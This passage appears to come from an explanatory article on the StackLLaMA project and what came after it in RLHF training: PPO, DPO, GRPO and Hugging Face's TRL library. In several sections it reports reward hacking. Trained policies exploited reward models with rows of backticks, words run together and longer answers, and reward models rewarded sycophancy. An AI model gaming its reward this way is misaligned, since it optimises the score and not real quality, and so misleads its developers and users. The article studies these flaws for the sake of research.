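These habits affect StackLLaMA's data in two ways. The scoring rule counts votes and adds a point for acceptance, but acceptance also attracts votes, so the questioner's choice counts twice. The dataset also gives extra weight to the questions with the least reliable votes. Burghardt and colleagues found that position, length and acceptance predicted votes better as the number of answers grew, and a question with two answers supplies at most one preference pair, while a question with five or more can supply ten.

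### PPO with other feedback

Poor feedback would explain why PPO has done better elsewhere. Santacroce and colleagues found that the same method that lost narrowly on Stack Exchange won clearly on summarising Reddit posts, where GPT-4 preferred LoRA-PPO to supervised fine-tuning by 44.8 to 31.6 percent. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) also reports large gains on this task, which increased with model size. Its models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model. Rasul and Tunstall worked on both this paper and StackLLaMA. The paper lists more than 20 implementation details, so careful engineering probably mattered as well as the feedback.

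Summarising is also a narrower task. Santacroce and colleagues found that PPO's summaries contained more of the reference text's words, and they suggest this could be because the summaries were longer.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested the data more directly by changing the dataset and keeping the rest of the method fixed. Lambert, of the StackLLaMA team, was a co-author. The researchers used Tülu 2, an open 13-billion-parameter model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. They compared PPO with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. They averaged scores across six benchmark categories, including reasoning, coding, truthfulness and safety.

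Tülu 2 scored 56.8 before this training. After training on 60,908 Stack Exchange pairs, it scored 56.7 with DPO and 57.3 with PPO. With the same number of pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which a language model rates answers on several separate qualities, it scored 61.0 with DPO and 62.2 with PPO. Switching from Stack Exchange votes to these ratings therefore raised the PPO score by 4.9 points, compared with a gain of 0.6 from switching from DPO to PPO on the Stack Exchange data.

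Even with 500,000 Stack Exchange pairs, DPO scored 57.8, slightly below the 58.0 it scored with 9,270 human-rated examples from another dataset, HelpSteer. The larger set raised the truthfulness score from 56.6 to 67.4 but lowered the coding score from 45.1 to 39.6, even though many of the questions are about programming. These benchmarks measure general ability, so a model could gain little on them and still write better forum answers. Singhal and colleagues found that DPO also lengthened answers when trained on the Stack Exchange pairs, from 203 to 248 tokens.

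### Shortcuts in newer reward models

Reward models still had this weakness in 2025. In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) write that reward models use features such as length, an agreeable tone and sycophancy (agreeing with users regardless of the facts) in place of quality. Their method, PRISM, changes the reward model's loss to address several of these shortcuts at once, whereas most earlier remedies dealt with one at a time.

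The first change requires a larger difference between the two scores when a pair of answers is alike in length, tone and the other listed features, so the reward model has to base the preference on something else. The second penalises any correlation between the scores and each feature within a batch. PRISM made reward models more accurate on several kinds of data unlike their training data, and policies trained with them relied less on the shortcuts. But developers have to name each shortcut in advance and supply a way to measure it, and a list of length, tone and sycophancy would not have included rows of backticks.

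Developers can do without a learned reward model when a program can check the answers. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* describes how reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, learn from such checks. Their developers often dropped the KL penalty as well, so that the models could learn more freely. Developers have since brought back limits on drift as models began to use tools on a large scale, but they now limit how far the model moves from the policy that generated the training samples, not from a fixed reference model. A program can run the code in some Stack Overflow answers, but it can't similarly test advice on how men and women speak differently in Korean, another of the questions in Singhal and colleagues' samples.

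## How the recipe was used and what replaced it

### Documented reuse

Other researchers reused StackLLaMA's data more than its finished model. Zhu, Ivison, Singhal and their colleagues all trained on the Stack Exchange pairs, while others tested the reward model or rebuilt the experiment. They used StackLLaMA mainly as a convenient public case for trying a new method or looking for a suspected fault.

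The pairs also became a built-in option in torchtune, a fine-tuning library from the developers of the machine-learning framework PyTorch. Torchtune's *stack_exchange_paired_dataset* function downloads them from von Werra's account on the Hub and prepares them for preference training. It also accepts other datasets with a similar layout. By default, training counts only the tokens of the answers, whereas StackLLaMA's supervised fine-tuning also counted those of the questions. The function's existence doesn't show how many people have used it.

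StackLLaMA was for years the standard complete example in TRL. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* for version 0.12.1 listed it as "End-to-end RLHF training of a Llama model on Stack exchange dataset". Another page linked to three scripts, for supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. Hugging Face kept the scripts in a folder for research projects, which it described as less maintained but useful for reference.

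The current library no longer includes the scripts. By November 2025, behroozazarkhalili and Gallouédec had deleted the research folder in a change titled *Remove obsolete research_projects directory*, which removed 2,316 lines. They kept the manual's page on training StackLLaMA. The scripts remain in the repository's history and in copies such as *trl-sandbox*, which the user ivangabriele uploaded in about mid-2025.

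StackLLaMA's influence on people who didn't use its files is harder to show. Zhou (2026), in *Build Your Own Post-training Pipeline*, still teaches supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and PPO, but presents them as the ChatGPT pipeline. Any resemblance to StackLLaMA may be because both follow OpenAI's published method. CarperAI gives more specific credit in *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X*, the home page of trlX, where it thanks von Werra for TRL, "a library that initially inspired this repo". But trlX was already in use before StackLLaMA came out, so the credit belongs to the library rather than the example.

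### StableVicuna's claim to be first

Stability AI released StableVicuna on 28 April 2023, 23 days after StackLLaMA. In its announcement, *Stability AI releases StableVicuna, the AI World's First Open Source RLHF LLM Chatbot*, the company called it "the first large-scale open source chatbot" trained with RLHF. The company named TRL among the available tools but did not mention StackLLaMA.

| | StackLLaMA | StableVicuna |
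|---|---|---|
| Starting model | LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | Vicuna, 13 billion parameters |
| Text for supervised fine-tuning | Stack Exchange questions and answers | Conversations and instructions from three datasets |
| Preference data | Stack Exchange votes | 516,731 comparisons from three datasets |
| Training library | TRL | trlX |
| Intended use | Teaching RLHF | General conversation |

Stability AI's claim holds only if "chatbot" means a general conversational assistant. StackLLaMA had already taken a LLaMA model through all three stages of RLHF, but it answered single questions in the style of Stack Exchange. StackLLaMA itself followed an earlier open RLHF project, the trlX summarisation walkthrough, which appeared in January.

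StableVicuna and StackLLaMA were open source only in a limited sense. Stability AI published only the differences between StableVicuna's weights and LLaMA's, so users still had to apply to Meta for the original weights, as they did for StackLLaMA.

The two projects used more similar feedback than the table suggests. About two thirds of StableVicuna's comparisons (348,718) came from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset based on Reddit votes. StableVicuna's developers combined these with 160,800 labels that Anthropic had collected for helpfulness and harmlessness, and 7,213 comparisons from the volunteer project Open Assistant. StackLLaMA's reward model used only one source of feedback.

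### From PPO to DPO

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published DPO in May 2023, less than two months after StackLLaMA. It has the same goal as StackLLaMA's PPO stage, which is to maximise r − β · KL. For any given reward, the best possible policy for that goal has a known formula:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here x is a question, y is an answer, and π(y | x) is the probability that a model gives that answer. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. No program can calculate it in practice because there are too many possible answers.

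DPO avoids the calculation by rearranging the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β · log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

The loss for StackLLaMA's reward model used only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same question. Both scores contain the same β · log Z(x), so it cancels out. If y_j is the preferred answer and y_k the other one, the loss becomes

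loss = −log σ( β · log [π(y_j | x) / π_ref(y_j | x)] − β · log [π(y_k | x) / π_ref(y_k | x)] )

This loss is computed from only the policy and the reference model. For example, with β at 0.1, training might raise the log probability of the preferred answer from −60 to −55 and lower that of the other answer from −50 to −53. The difference inside σ is then 0.1 × 5 − 0.1 × (−3) = 0.8, and the loss is 0.37. A reward model that scored the two answers 1.2 and 0.4 would have the same loss.

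| Part of the pipeline | StackLLaMA with PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Yes | Yes |
| Preference pairs | Train the reward model | Train the policy |
| Reference model | Yes | Yes |
| Separate reward model | Yes | No |
| Value function | Yes | No |
| New answers generated during training | Yes | No |

Generating answers is slow, and PPO has many settings that can make a run fail, so these savings mattered to small teams. Hugging Face soon applied DPO to StackLLaMA's data. The documentation index for its *TRL* library lists a tutorial, *Fine-tune Llama 2 with DPO*, dated 8 August 2023. The resulting model is in Kashif Rasul's *stack-llama-2* repository, which is labelled with the same paired dataset. The repository contains the complete weights, about 13.5 gigabytes, instead of a small adapter, because Meta's licence for Llama 2 let developers distribute modified versions.

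With DPO, the policy learns only from existing answers, so it cannot discover a trick such as the rows of backticks by trial and error. DPO does not correct the votes, however, and the model that Singhal and colleagues trained with it still wrote longer answers.

The loss also has a weakness, because it depends only on the difference between the two answers. If the preferred answer's log probability falls from −60 to −62 while the other's falls from −50 to −60, the difference is again 0.8 and the loss is again 0.37, although the policy has become less likely to give the better answer. Huang and colleagues observed that DPO generally lowered its implied rewards for both answers. DPO also predicted human preferences in held-out pairs less accurately than an ordinary reward model, across three model sizes and four random seeds. They suspect this is partly because DPO must change the probabilities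 of many tokens to represent a preference, while a reward model only has to change one number.

DPO spread despite these drawbacks. All seven of StackLLaMA's authors also worked on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model that the H4 team released in October 2023. The team trained it with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, using comparisons from UltraFeedback instead of forum votes. TRL's page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, also lists Llama 3 as a model trained with DPO (Hugging Face's *TRL*).

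### Repairing PPO

PPO remained in use, and in March 2024 Huang and colleagues tried to make it reproducible. They used the task on which OpenAI had first shown large gains, summarising Reddit posts, because summaries are short and their faults are easier to spot than those of long technical answers. They trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, with four random seeds for each size. They used a single learning rate throughout, so the result did not depend on a search for favourable settings.

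Several of the 25 details they list concern small choices that can spoil a run without causing an error:

- **Dropout.** Its randomness gives the same answer a different probability each time. That makes the KL penalty unreliable and moves PPO's ratio ρ away from 1 before the policy has changed. They turned dropout off at every stage.
- **Padding.** Many developers use the end-of-sequence token as padding too. The program then hides that token from the loss during supervised fine-tuning, and the model doesn't learn when to stop. StackLLaMA's packed training text needed no padding, so it avoided this particular problem.
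- **Unfinished answers.** The reward model learned to score a text only at its end-of-sequence token. An answer that never reaches one has no meaningful score, so the program gives it a fixed score of −1.
- **The value function.** They started it as a copy of the reward model, whereas StackLLaMA added a small layer to the policy.

With these details in place, GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80 percent of the time. PPO's summaries were longer than those from supervised fine-tuning, but PPO still did better when the researchers compared summaries of similar length. The Stack Exchange experiments gave weaker evidence, because a reward for length alone did as well as PPO.

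Even with the repair, two of the 1-billion-parameter runs drifted to KL divergences of about 50 and 85. They earned more total reward than the other runs after the penalty, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20 percent of the time. Their policies had learned to run words together without spaces, another case of reward hacking. The reward model may have been too weak to prevent this. At 1 billion parameters it agreed with GPT-3.5's preferences only about 40 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent at 6.9 billion.

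Hugging Face based TRL's present PPO trainer on this work. In its own test, Hugging Face trained a 1-billion-parameter model using Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned and reward models. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the PPO model's summaries were preferred 64.7 percent of the time, compared with 33.0 percent for the model before reinforcement learning. This shows that the new code can improve summarisation, but the test did not cover Stack Exchange answers. The trainer also uses a separate value model, so it loses some of StackLLaMA's memory savings.

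### TRL in 2026

By the time PPO worked more reliably in TRL, many developers had moved on to other methods. Version 1.0 of the library, released on 31 March 2026, has more than 75 training methods and 3 million downloads a month. Hugging Face divides the methods into a stable part, where it promises not to break users' code without a major new version, and an experimental part, where it makes no such promise. The stable part includes supervised fine-tuning, DPO, reward modelling and two reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and RLOO. PPO is in the experimental part. Hugging Face decides where to put a method by weighing how many people use it against how much work it takes to maintain, not by how well it trains models.

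GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, comes from DeepSeekMath, a 2024 paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, which later used the method to train its reasoning model R1. Like PPO, it has the policy write new answers during training. But it dispenses with the value function by generating several answers to each question and comparing them with one another:

A_i = (r_i − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

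Suppose the policy writes four answers to a mathematics problem and only one is correct. A program gives the correct answer a reward of 1 and the others 0. Subtracting the average reward (0.25) and dividing by the sample standard deviation (0.5) gives the correct answer an advantage of 1.5 and each wrong answer −0.5. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem. RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) is similar, but it only subtracts the average reward of the other answers, which here gives advantages of 1 and −0.33.

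The reward in this example comes from checking the answer against the known solution, not from a model of human preferences. Such checks brought back the sampling loop that DPO had removed. They can score any answer the policy writes, including solutions not found in any dataset, while DPO needs existing preference pairs. Developers also don't have to collect preferences or train a reward model. A policy can still exploit a badly designed check, and Hugging Face plans automatic warnings for this and for groups in which all the rewards are nearly equal.

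Of the 44 entries in *Examples*, Hugging Face's September 2026 list of examples for TRL, 19 are named after GRPO. Their tasks include Sudoku, driving in a simulator and querying databases. None of the 44 uses PPO or StackLLaMA. TRL had reached version 1.14 by 10 September, when *Async GRPO with LoRA across HF Jobs* (Dirhoussi, 2026) described a new use for LoRA adapters. The trainer and the programs that generate answers can run on separate machines and exchange only an adapter of a few megabytes after an update. Rasul, of the StackLLaMA team, was a co-author.

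Training on human preferences continues alongside these newer methods. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a November talk, Lambert (2026) listed it with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from checkable rewards as the main ways to train a model after pretraining. Developers now often repeat the preference stage over many rounds. In each round, the model writes new answers, a reward model or another language model judges them, and the developers update the model with DPO, PPO or rejection sampling, which keeps only the best answers for further training. Lambert warned that people without large resources are rapidly losing the ability to carry out the complete process at the level of the leading models.
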